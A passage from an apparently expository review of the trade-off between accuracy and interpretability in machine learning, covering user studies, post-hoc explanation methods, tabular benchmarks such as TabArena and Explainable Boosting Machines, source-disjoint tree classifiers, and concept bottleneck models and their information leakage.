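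The surveys offer only limited support for black boxes. All participants, including those given the plain forest, saw how important each variable was to the model overall, which nearly gave away the answer to the second question. Some participants misread the question as being about the particular student or house. Each person also answered each question only once per model, so the surveys could easily have missed a modest difference. They are better evidence that the type of model is a poor guide to what people will understand.

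The accuracy results also depended on the measure. On both tasks, the most accurate black box was only 0.01 more accurate than the most accurate interpretable model, and logistic regression had a higher AUC than any of the black boxes. But assessors who can visit only a quarter of the houses care most about the quarter with the highest scores. In that quarter, 85% of XGBoost's picks were above the price threshold, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. On the student data, the best models of each kind tied at 77%. The surveys included neither XGBoost nor logistic regression, so Bell and colleagues did not test how well people understand the most accurate models.

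If interpretability brought no practical benefit, there would be no reason to give up accuracy for it. Grote and Buchholz think it is too early to conclude from such experiments that it brings none. Most participants are not experts, have little at stake and have never used the model before, and practice might reduce the information overload. The participants in Bell and colleagues' study worked in the relevant fields, so the objection about expertise applies less to them, but they spent only about ten minutes on the survey.

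### When users prefer a model they can explain

Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, asked 40 experts who estimate costs for a German carmaker to choose between models for a task from their own work. These experts estimate costs when, for example, designers change a feature such as a panoramic roof. They could choose linear regression, boosted regression or case-based reasoning, which looks up similar past products. Hammann and Wouters measured each model's error on the company's data and told the participants the results.

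| Model | Average error (normalised) | Explainability rating (out of 7) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning | 13.84 | 6.69 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 10.96 | 6.08 | 47% |
| Boosted regression | 8.77 | 2.67 | 26% |

Even among these three models, the trade-off between error and explainability is not constant. Moving from case-based reasoning to linear regression reduces the error by 2.88 and the explainability rating by 0.61 points. Moving from linear regression to boosted regression reduces the error by another 2.19 but lowers the rating by another 3.41 points. This may be why linear regression was the most popular choice.

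Each expert considered 16 scenarios and rated each from 1 (accuracy matters most) to 10 (explainability matters most). The average was 5.68, close to the midpoint. Ratings averaged about 0.9 points higher when the estimated cost was 20% over target rather than 5%, and also when production was 66 months away rather than 45. They were about 0.4 points higher for unpredictable projects. Having an earlier version of the car to compare with made no significant difference.

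Hammann and Wouters attribute the pattern to how much people need to question the model. When a product is far over its target cost, managers want to know why, and a rough estimate is enough to show there is a problem. When it is close to the target, only an accurate estimate can show whether more savings are needed.

The scenarios were imaginary, and most participants had little experience with machine learning. The researchers also chose three models they expected to show a trade-off. The results are therefore evidence about when users would accept a loss of accuracy, but not about whether a better interpretable model could avoid that loss.

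### Keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards

People who want both accuracy and an explanation could keep a black-box model and add a post-hoc explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023) call this "fool's gold" in *Algorithmic Explainability*. They accept that an interpretable model may be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, but think it is better to acknowledge that loss openly.

Rudin disagrees with them about how often accuracy suffers but also opposes post-hoc explanation. IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, an article from an Australian association for analytics professionals, gives the argument. If a simple explanation captured everything the black box does, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. An explanation that is not fully faithful must sometimes be wrong. Rudin adds, "If a tenth of the explanations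 are wrong, you can't trust the explanations", and argues that people then can't trust the black box either.

An explanation can also match the black box's decisions and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose nearly all borrowers with late payments have heavy debt, and vice versa. An explanation that mentions only late payments would then match nearly every decision of a black box that uses only debt. A borrower who followed that explanation and caught up on payments, but still had heavy debt, would be refused again.

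Rudin shows that some error is unavoidable, but not how much. Selbæk and Hammer measured this error in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026) by turning explanations back into predictors. They took each variable's effect from the explanation, added up the effects, and compared the total with the black box's prediction for new cases. They fitted only the overall level, so a good score had to come from the explanation.

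A black box might use two yes/no variables, late payments and heavy debt, each of which applies to half of applicants independently of the other.

| Applicant | Black box's probability of default | Rebuilt from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0% |
| Heavy debt only | 20% | 30% |
| Late payments only | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 80% | 70% |

The explanation is a *partial dependence plot*, which shows the black box's average prediction when one variable is set to the same value for everybody. If everybody had late payments, the average prediction would be 55%, and if nobody did, it would be 15%. These are respectively 20 points above and 20 points below the overall average of 35%. The same calculation for debt gives 15 points above and below the overall average. The rebuilt prediction for an applicant with both is therefore 35 + 20 + 15 = 70%.

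The rebuilt predictions account for 86% of the variance in the black box's predictions, and the interaction between late payments and debt accounts for the other 14%. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the variables are independent, no other sum of separate effects has a lower average squared error.

This guarantee fails when the variables are dependent. Suppose that 30% of applicants have both problems, 60% have neither, and 5% have each problem alone. The plot still averages over late payers without heavy debt as if they were common, so it shows late payments adding 34 points to the risk, while the best sum would use about 39. The rebuilt predictions account for 94% of the variance, more than before, because few applicants now have only one problem. The best sum would account for 96%. Dependence causes this shortfall of about 2 points, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 4.

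Rescaling the effects to fit the black box would close the gap in this example, so improvement from rescaling is a sign of dependence between the variables. In simulated data with independent variables, Selbæk and Hammer found that rescaling barely improved the match. With a correlation of 0.30 between variables, the improvement was about 1% to 2%. With a correlation of 0.85, it was about 4% for random forests and 59% for neural networks.

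They also tested the method on 13 real datasets, eight of them for classification. Besides partial dependence, they used SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects, a variant of partial dependence designed for dependent variables. The AUCs below measure how well each predictor ranked the true outcomes.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of four types | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained directly on the data | 0.900 |
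| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against following Rudin's advice. Keeping the black box gives an AUC of 0.917 instead of the additive model's 0.900, and the SHAP explanation conveys nearly as much about the outcome as the additive model would. They attribute the additive model's lower AUC to interactions, and any further loss in the rebuilt predictors to dependence among the variables.

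However, an explanation can predict outcomes well without describing the black box well. Across all 13 datasets, the predictors rebuilt from SHAP accounted for about 80% of the variance in the black boxes' predictions, and those rebuilt from LIME for 54%. The interactions they leave out are the ones the black box uses to outperform the additive model, so the explanation is likely to be least reliable when keeping the black box helps most. An additive model avoids this problem because readers see the same terms that determine its decisions.

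The difference of 0.017 is also only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, because it compares the average of four black boxes with one kind of additive model. The best black box might have a larger lead, and a better interpretable model might narrow the gap. Selbæk and Hammer also left out a dataset on which partial dependence reproduced one black box far less well than a constant prediction would have. They acknowledge that this removed a clear real example of the failure their theory describes.

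Their test does not measure whether a person could use an explanation, so an explanation spread over forty variables could score well and still be useless to a reader. A short explanation may also be unfaithful. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, two common measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few variables ranked the intact version above the damaged one only about a third of the time.

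## How large the gap is on tabular data

Rudin expects interpretable models to lose the least accuracy on tables of named variables, such as credit records and patient charts. The claim is also easiest to check on these tables, because researchers can run many methods on hundreds of public datasets. The gaps they find range from zero to more than half the scale. Much of that variation comes from the data, but some comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

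### Setting up a fair comparison

The accuracy gap is the difference between the best available models of each kind, so researchers can misjudge it by putting too little effort into either one. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark meant to show methods at their best. It tested most of its 16 methods with a default setting and 200 random alternatives, and also averaged the predictions of several settings of the same method. CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first without averaging, but three other methods overtook it when averaging was used.

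The choice of datasets can matter just as much. Erickson and colleagues went through 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The ones they rejected included duplicates, artificial problems, tables made from images, and datasets with fewer than 500 training cases. Only 13 of the 196 datasets used in one earlier comparison passed.

TabArena runs every method on the variables as supplied, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that reworking the variables could change the ranking. People who build interpretable models put much of their work into this reworking. In the FICO challenge, dividing the variables into ranges mattered more than the choice of algorithm. So a leaderboard shows the gap for someone who runs a standard program, and the gap may be smaller for a team that knows the data.

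Researchers also have to decide which models a person could read. An additive model with 10 curves has the same form as one with 178, but hardly anyone would read all 178 curves.

### Explainable Boosting Machines

Several of these benchmarks include the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model of the same kind as the pneumonia model that revealed the asthma error. Its score is

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

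Each variable has its own curve, f₁, f₂ and so on, and a limited number of pairs have a joint term, such as f₁₂. The program learns the curves by boosting small trees, each of which may use only one variable. When training ends, it adds up all the trees that use age, for example, to get a single curve that shows how much each age adds to the score. This doesn't work for an ordinary boosted ensemble, because its trees mix variables. The program picks the pairs itself, but it considers combinations of three or more variables only if the user names them.

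Because of TabArena's averaging, the EBM that does best on a leaderboard may be less readable than a single EBM. Averaging the log-odds of several EBMs gives another additive model, because their curves for a feature such as age merge into one average curve. But if we average their probabilities instead, the curves no longer add up exactly to the final prediction.

### The strongest black boxes in late 2026

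Boosted trees were the usual black box for tables until *tabular foundation models* overtook them. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, on a very large number of tables. A lender, for example, can give it past applicants with their outcomes, add a new applicant, and get a prediction without training anything. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 29 million fitted numbers, trained entirely on artificial tables. Such a network works out each prediction from the past cases it is given, so it never produces a rule for the lender's applicants that anyone could inspect.

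By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the ten best entries on TabArena were all either tabular foundation models or automated systems that combine many models. TabArena ranks its entries by Elo rating, a system from chess. A method that leads another by d points should do better in a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. Cheng and colleagues give ratings from October 2026 for TabArena and for BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that also tests methods on later time periods and on new groups of cases.

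| Method | TabArena (51 datasets) | BeyondArena (142 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM, a foundation model | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,410 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

TabFM's lead over LightGBM corresponds to winning 89% of comparisons on TabArena but only 67% on BeyondArena. Foundation models are still ahead when new cases differ from the old ones, as they often do in practice, but by much less. Boosted trees remain the best choice for some tables. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, by mindfulmodeler, cites another benchmark's rule of thumb favoring them for two-class datasets with more than 44,000 rows, and for smaller datasets with many categorical variables.

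When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, the EBM ranked below LightGBM and XGBoost but above the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction. If the EBM still ranks below LightGBM, TabFM should beat it in at least 89% of comparisons.

Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win, so a lead of 0.001 in AUC counts as much as a lead of 0.1. Cheng and colleagues also report how far each method falls short of the best method on each dataset. On TabArena, the average shortfall is 17% for LightGBM and 7% for TabFM. If LightGBM has an AUC of 0.90 on a task, it puts 10% of pairs in the wrong order, and removing 17% of those errors would raise the AUC to about 0.917. A method can therefore lose most of its comparisons while trailing the best method by only one or two hundredths of AUC.

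### Studies across many datasets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings, which brought the total to 68,500 runs. They concluded that tabular data show "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This conclusion contradicts the idea that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but there could still be a small gap on average, or a large one on a few datasets. They first released the study in September 2024, before the foundation models that now lead the benchmarks.

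*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model, on 430 datasets in all, and also found that neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more variables, although their advantage had narrowed over the years.

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp used a much stricter definition of interpretability. They allowed only decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions with no more than seven elements, and compared the best of these with the best black box on 90 datasets. In their INSEAD Knowledge article *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, they write that an interpretable model sacrificed no accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets, but in the study itself the best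 black box scored higher on 69% of them. The article may count very small losses as no loss, or the figure may have been reversed by mistake. The losses were small on most datasets and very large on a few, and on some others the small models were clearly more accurate.

The study may understate the gap because its black boxes did not include boosted trees or foundation models. On the datasets where a black box was ahead, training small models to copy its predictions instead of the original labels narrowed the gap on average, possibly because the black box had already smoothed out some of the noise.

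Billa and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but they compared the methods only with one another, so their results don't measure the gap to black boxes. They do show how hard it is to find the best interpretable model, which is part of measuring that gap. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas usually performed best. On the 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently best. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method from a dataset's size, class balance and other properties, but this gave no useful guidance for classification, so anyone who wants the best interpretable classifier has to try several.

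Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly search for a small model take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The developer bears this extra training time, which is separate from any loss of accuracy.

### Trees that share no variables

None of these studies varied how independent the outputs were. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) came closest, with a classifier whose trees are source-disjoint, meaning that no two trees use the same variable.

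The program first builds a set of columns consisting of the original variables, yes/no patterns that each use at most two variables, and arithmetic combinations of two variables, such as a product or a difference. The user caps the patterns and the combinations at 50 or 100 each, so a heart-disease dataset with 13 variables gives at most 113 or 213 columns. The program records which original variables each column comes from.

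It then grows up to ten small trees. As in boosting, it fits each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. But once a tree has used a variable, no later tree can use that variable or any column derived from it. If the first tree splits patients by type of chest pain and by a reading from an exercise test, the second tree can use neither.

Finally, the program discards the trees' leaf values and keeps only the groups into which the trees divide the patients. A single logistic regression then assigns new weights to these groups and to the columns that no tree used, which Krishnamoorthy calls direct terms. A penalty on large weights reduces many of them to zero. The program fits all the weights together, whereas ordinary boosting never changes the values from early trees, even when later trees make them unsuitable. When Krishnamoorthy kept the old leaf values instead, mean AUC fell from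 0.830 to 0.809.

A patient's score is then

log-odds = constant + one group weight from each tree + direct terms

Krishnamoorthy compared this classifier with five others on 12 datasets, most of them medical. Krishnamoorthy measured the models' readability by counting the conditions, such as "age above 50", that an auditor would have to read to check a whole model or a single prediction.

| Method | Mean AUC | Conditions in the model, mean | Conditions in the model, median | Conditions per prediction, mean |
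|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 | 514 | 28.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 | 1,034 | 279.2 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 | 4,844 | 341.7 |
| LightGBM | 0.836 | 3,244 | 1,245 | 317.5 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 | 68 | 78.1 |
| Source-disjoint trees | 0.830 | 72 | 37 | 30.0 |

The source-disjoint trees scored only 0.008 below XGBoost, with about one twenty-fifth as many conditions. The EBM was the most accurate model of any kind, so anyone who accepts EBMs as interpretable gives up no accuracy in this comparison. Requiring a model short enough to read in full lowers accuracy by 0.022, the difference between the EBM and RuleFit.

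The EBM usually needed far fewer conditions than its average of 13,597, because one dataset, on epileptic seizures, accounts for 89% of the total. On a typical dataset, it needed about half as many conditions as XGBoost. It also needed slightly fewer per prediction than the source-disjoint trees. The count treats every step in a curve as a separate condition, although a doctor can take in a whole curve at a glance. On the breast-cancer data, 12,593 conditions come from 30 curves and a few pairs at most.

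A short model can still be hard to interpret. One of Krishnamoorthy's heart-disease rules tests whether a patient's blood pressure, multiplied by a code for the result of a heart scan, is above 290. This counts as a single condition but has no obvious medical meaning. The rules also change with the training sample. When Krishnamoorthy trained the classifier on 15 different splits of the heart-disease data, no exact combination of three or more variables appeared in more than four of the splits. On the breast-cancer data, rules with different variables often picked out nearly the same patients.

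The most revealing comparison is with RuleFit, which also adds up weighted rules and was about as accurate and as short, but whose rules may share variables. On a crab dataset, two of its rules each covered 38 animals, 36 of them the same, but their weights were −1.23 and +0.17. Neither weight alone shows how those measurements affect the result. Giving each tree separate variables prevents this kind of conflict between trees, which is a better argument for separate variables than the number of conditions.

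### What separate variables cost

In the default version, two trees never share a variable, but direct terms may share variables with one another and, apparently, with the trees. One of Krishnamoorthy's proofs assumes that direct terms and trees share no variables, but the published algorithm rejects only columns that a tree has already used, not other columns built from the same variables.

Krishnamoorthy therefore also tested a strict version, in which no two terms of any kind may share a variable. Mean AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.813, and the average number of conditions fell from 72 to 61. Direct terms fell from about 12 per model to between one and two. AUC was lower on ten of the 12 datasets, unchanged on one and higher on one. This comparison directly measures how much AUC is lost by requiring source-disjointness, at least for the final step from partly separate to fully separate terms,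 but it does not measure the effect of requiring conditional independence.

The loss from the strict rule varied widely between datasets. It was at most 0.006 on the three datasets with the most variables (178, 30 and 19), but 0.047 on a South African heart-disease dataset with nine. This is probably because, when a dataset has many variables, another can often replace one that is already taken, whereas when it has few, each may be needed in several places.

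The loss in accuracy also depends on whether a person or a program divides up the variables. Krishnamoorthy's program divides them greedily, so an early tree can take a variable that would have been more useful in another tree. In the ten-score loan model, people grouped the variables by subject, and this grouping did not reduce accuracy. A better division might have reduced the loss of 0.017 here.

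There is less evidence on what the trees lose by not sharing variables, because Krishnamoorthy did not test a version that differed only in this. In the closest test, XGBoost received the same vocabulary and could reuse any column in any tree. It reached 0.832, hardly better than 0.830.

All of these averages come from small datasets. Three have between 87 and 106 cases, and only the seizure data would meet TabArena's minimum of 500 training cases. One of the three covers 88 surgical patients. A test set of a fifth of them has about 5 patients in the smaller class and 13 in the larger, which makes 65 pairs with one patient from each class. Putting one more pair in the wrong order lowers the AUC by 0.015, almost twice the average gap between XGBoost and the source-disjoint trees. Krishnamoorthy repeated the tests on 15 splits, which helps, but all the splits reuse the same 88 patients. All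 six methods scored below 0.5 on this dataset, which is worse than guessing, so its results are not useful for judging which method is better.

Krishnamoorthy also tried only eight settings per method and included no foundation model, so the gap to the best black box of late 2026 could be larger than in the table.

### Why the gap varies

The comparison in *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) shows how much the gap varies between datasets. The scores are macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight.

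| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Bank customers who leave | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover types | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phases of hand gestures | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On the car ratings, the gap is 0.616 if we try only logistic regression, but 0.042 with a decision tree. If we take the better of these two simple models for each dataset, the gap ranges from 0.015 on the credit and bank data to 0.190 on the gesture data.

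Interactions are one cause of these differences. A plain weighted sum cannot represent any of them, and an EBM can represent only those between two variables. Suppose the shop that checks card payments had three yes/no outputs, and a payment was fraudulent exactly when the number of yeses was odd. No sum of single and paired terms could classify more than seven of the eight combinations correctly, and if all eight were equally common, knowing any two answers would not help predict fraud. Real tables seem rarely to be this extreme, since EBMs do so well on them. One of Krishnamoorthy's datasets does require interactions. On it, the source-disjoint trees reached an AUC of only 0.883 with the original variables alone, but 1.000 with the full vocabulary. The black boxes scored between 0.998 and 1.000.

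Sample size used to have a fairly predictable effect. Estimation error limited flexible models on small datasets, but they outperformed simpler models on large ones. The review by Doohan and colleagues fits this pattern, as do Krishnamoorthy's results. In the latter, the EBM scored higher on average, but LightGBM beat it by 0.996 to 0.991 on the seizure data, which has 11,500 cases.

Foundation models weaken that argument. They have already been trained on other tables, so they don't have to learn everything from a few hundred cases. Erickson and colleagues found that these models did best on the smaller datasets, where simple models used to be safest. TabArena has a minimum dataset size, so its results don't show whether this holds for the very small medical datasets that Krishnamoorthy used.

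Noise narrows the gap. In the INSEAD and Antwerp study, black boxes had a smaller advantage on datasets with more irrelevant information, and a larger one where a straight boundary could not separate the classes. Noise may also be a weak point of foundation models. TabAbax's training data exclude artificial tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the model may therefore do worse on real data with a weak signal. Data on loan defaults and many medical outcomes have a weak signal.

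The last factor is how small the model has to be. Models with at most seven elements scored lower than black boxes on most datasets, while EBMs of unlimited length had the highest average in Krishnamoorthy's comparison. Elhadri and colleagues built a model that is closer to a black box. They trained a neural network, broke its internal signals into separate features, described each feature with a short rule, and added up the features to make the prediction. This scored 0.634 on the gesture data, almost level with XGBoost's 0.638, but a prediction uses 32 features on average there and 115 on the forest data. The prediction is the exact sum of the features, but the rules describe those features only partially. On a dataset about incomes, the rule for one feature covered 76% of the cases that strongly activated it, and the rule for another covered 24%.

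## How large the gap is on images, with human-named concepts as outputs

Unlike a column in a table of loan applicants, a single pixel has no meaning. Moving a bird slightly to the left in a photo changes nearly every pixel, although the bird is the same. A classifier that decides from a few readable outputs must therefore first learn to produce those outputs from the image.

A *concept bottleneck model* does this with concepts that people have named, such as "red on the wing" in a photo of a bird or "bone spurs" in an X-ray. It consists of two functions:

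concepts = g(image),  label = f(concepts)

The first function, g, is usually a deep network. The second, f, is often a weighted sum for each class and has no access to the image. The concepts are the outputs, and f is the combining rule. To train such a model, people generally have to label both the concepts and the classes in the training images.

One network usually computes all the concepts from the whole image, so they are not source-disjoint. The concepts also tend to occur together. For example, a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat. The function g is also still a black box.

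### Identifying a bird and correcting a concept

Suppose a model has to tell two species apart from three yes/no concepts. It adds up these points for each species:

| Concept | Red-winged blackbird | Brewer's blackbird |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0 | 1 |
| Black body | +2 | +2 |
| Red on the wing | +4 | −2 |
| Pale eye | −1 | +2 |

A photo shows a red-winged blackbird with its red patch in shadow. The network g detects a black body but no red on the wing and no pale eye. The scores are 2 for the red-winged blackbird and 3 for Brewer's blackbird. The difference of 1 is the log-odds in favour of Brewer's blackbird, so the odds are e¹, or 2.7 to 1, and the probability is 73%.

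A birdwatcher who reads the three concepts can see the mistake and change "red on the wing" to yes. The scores become 6 and 1, and the probability of a red-winged blackbird rises to 99.3%. Researchers call such a correction an *intervention*. It needs no retraining, and the birdwatcher only has to know what the wing looks like, not which species the bird is.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) shows a model's explanation for a rose-breasted grosbeak, which it identified correctly with a probability of 83%. The strongest evidence was that neither the belly nor the breast had a solid pattern, followed by a multi-coloured breast. Much of the listed evidence is the absence of a feature, which people may find harder to use. The first few items also partly overlap, so a reader who treated them as separate would count some evidence twice.

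### Three ways to train the two functions

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways of training, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for them. Let x be the image, c the true concepts, y the true label, L_c the error in the concepts and L_y the error in the label.

- Independent training chooses g to minimise L_c(g(x), c), and f to minimise L_y(f(c), y).
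- Sequential training chooses g in the same way, and then f to minimise L_y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training chooses both at once to minimise λ L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y).

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts, so it isn't exposed to g's mistakes until the model is in use. In sequential training, f learns from g's predictions and can adjust for its usual mistakes. If g often misses red on wings, for example, f can learn to give less weight to a prediction that red is absent. Joint training also adjusts g to improve f's output. The number λ sets how much the concepts count in joint training, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concepts.

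"Independent" here means only that the two functions are trained separately. The concepts may still depend strongly on one another, as black crowns and black throats do.

The first results came from Koh and colleagues, who tested all three methods on CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. The jointly trained model identified about 80% of the test photos correctly, the other two about 76%, and an ordinary network between 82% and 83%. In grading the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, the concept models made slightly smaller errors than the ordinary network.

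Most later studies use the same version of the bird data, with 112 concepts. In this version, every photo of a species has the same concept values, and those values are enough to identify the species. A model that recognised every concept could therefore be perfectly accurate. The gap comes entirely from mistakes in recognising concepts, not from information that the concepts leave out. Park's model gets 96% of concepts right, which still means four or five mistakes per photo.

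### How a concept can carry extra information

Joint training also encourages *leakage*, in which g's output for a concept carries information about the label that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

Suppose there are four equally common species, two with red on the wing and two without, and "red on the wing" is the only concept. If g reports it correctly, f knows which pair the bird belongs to but has to guess within the pair, so it is right half the time. Now suppose that g instead gives these probabilities of red on the wing:

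| Species | Red on the wing | Probability from g |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.1 |
| B | No | 0.3 |
| C | Yes | 0.7 |
| D | Yes | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the concept is still right for every bird. But f can now identify all four species from the one number.

This can lower the training loss. Suppose training measures both errors by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Without the code, the concept loss can be close to zero, but the label loss is ln 2, or 0.69, because f gives each of the two species a probability of 1/2. With the code, the concept loss averages 0.23 and the label loss can fall almost to zero. At λ = 1, the total drops from 0.69 to about 0.23.

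At λ = 5 the same code would add 5 × 0.23 = 1.16 to the loss, more than it removes, so using it would raise the total loss. But g could use 0.01, 0.03, 0.97 and 0.99 instead, and f could give the concept larger weights to magnify the differences. The concept loss would then be only 0.02, or 0.10 after multiplying by 5, and the code would again lower the total loss. Consistent with this, Parisini and colleagues found in practice that raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and that with λ above about 10 the models often learned the label badly.

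The explanation is now false. The model outputs a 30% chance of red on the wing as its code for species B, but a reader would take this for uncertainty about the wing. If a birdwatcher confirms that there is no red and sets the value to 0, f will choose species A, whose code is closest to 0. Correcting the value for every bird this way would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%, although every correction is true.

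Parisini and colleagues produced an extreme case with computer-generated images of shapes. They trained one model with λ at 0.1 and another with λ at 0.01, and both were perfect on the usual measures, concept accuracy and label accuracy. But when the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, the first model was as accurate as a final step trained on true concepts, while the second was 67 percentage points less accurate.

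They therefore proposed measuring leakage directly. For concept i, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

Here cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ is the model's output for it and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before the concept is known, and I is the mutual information, the average reduction in that uncertainty from knowing the concept. With four equally common species, H(y) is 2 bits. Knowing whether the wing has red on it removes 1 bit, while knowing the coded output removes both. The score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so half of the information needed to identify the species has leaked. A companion score measures how much more information the outputs carry about one another than the true concepts do.

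Across eight datasets, models with higher CTL scores lost more accuracy when all their concepts were corrected, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. The score can still miss leakage, because it measures one concept at a time. In the card-payment example, neither answer alone is evidence of fraud, but the two together determine whether the payment is fraudulent. If g split a code between two concepts this way, both could score zero. A badly learned concept can also hide leakage, since its mistakes lower the mutual information while the code raises it.

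### Accuracy without the code

If g must output yes or no, 0.1 and 0.3 both become "no" and the code disappears. Concepts passed on this way are called *hard*, while those passed on as probabilities are *soft*. Independent training also removes the reason for such a code to form, because label errors never influence g, and f learns only from true concepts, which contain no code. Parisini and colleagues define models with both safeguards as free of leakage.

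*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy of each combination on the birds and on AwA2, which contains photos of 50 kinds of animal.

| Concepts | Training | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Joint | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Soft | Independent | 63.9% | 85.2% |
| Hard | Joint | 65.0% | 85.3% |
| Hard | Independent | 64.4% | 83.6% |

On birds, either safeguard alone lowers accuracy by six or seven points, and using both lowers it by no more than that. On animals, accuracy falls by two to four points.

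Leakage accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. A probability of 0.45 gives f legitimate information that a concept may well be present, but a hard model treats 0.45 and 0.02 alike. Park's hard model avoids much of this loss by applying f to different combinations of yes/no values and averaging the results, weighted by the probability g gives each combination. Its accuracy on birds was 67.3%, against 67.5% for a soft model. So some of the difference in the table probably reflects how the models handle uncertainty, and a designer can reduce that part without allowing leakage.

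### The gap to black boxes

Galliamov and colleagues also report a black box for each of three datasets. The third, aPY, has photos of everyday objects and animals.

| Dataset | Black box | Plain soft model, joint training | Best concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.9% | 70.8% | 77.8% |
| Animals | 89.3% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Objects (aPY) | 86.6% | 79.7% | 87.9% |

The gap is 14.1 points on birds and 0.7 on animals, and on aPY the best concept model is ahead by 1.3 points. These figures slightly favour the concept models, because the last column shows the best of up to 21 versions, chosen by test result. Even so, the gap is small on two of the three datasets. Telling 200 bird species apart depends on fine details, and a few wrong concepts can change the predicted species.

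The figure for birds is uncertain because it depends on training time and the choice of black box. The table's models with the simplest design trained for 100 passes through the data. With 1,000 passes, the plain soft model rose from 70.8% to 79.5%, and the version that Galliamov and colleagues propose reached 81.0%, which cuts the gap to 10.9 points. The gap would be less than two points against the ordinary network that Koh and colleagues used in 2020, which is about nine points less accurate than the black box used here. The larger gap is the relevant one, because the accuracy lost depends on the best available model.

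The longer training raises another doubt, because the plain model's species accuracy rose by almost nine points while its concept accuracy rose only from 95.6% to 95.7%. The concept probabilities may have improved without crossing the threshold, or f may have learned to use them better. Leakage would produce the same pattern.

Galliamov and colleagues try to prevent leakage with a training objective that favours concepts carrying information about the label, I(C;Y), and penalises information about the image, I(X;C). The aim is to keep only what is useful for the task. Adding this objective to the plain soft model raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% on birds and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY.

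They also report that leakage fell, but their measure is questionable. Parisini and colleagues criticise this older score because it tests only whether a concept carries information about other concepts, and because it is well above zero even for models that cannot leak. On birds, the hard, independently trained model scored 3.77, while the soft, jointly trained model with the new penalty scored about 2.0. If the score were reliable, the first model would leak more, even though hard concepts and independent training are both safeguards against leakage. A method that rewards information about the label could also encourage the kind of code described above, which this score would not detect. The steady rise in accuracy as the researchers corrected more concepts is better evidence than the score.

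### How many concepts a model needs

A person who wants to check a decision has to read the concepts, and 112 is a lot to read. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one model that can stop after the first 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or use them all. Before training, they put the concepts in order by repeatedly choosing the one with the highest value of

information about the label − average information shared with the concepts already chosen

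For example, "red chest" would add almost nothing after "red breast", so the shape of the beak might come next. This reduces repetition among the outputs but does not make them conditionally independent.

| Concepts used | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% |
| 16 | 63.2% |
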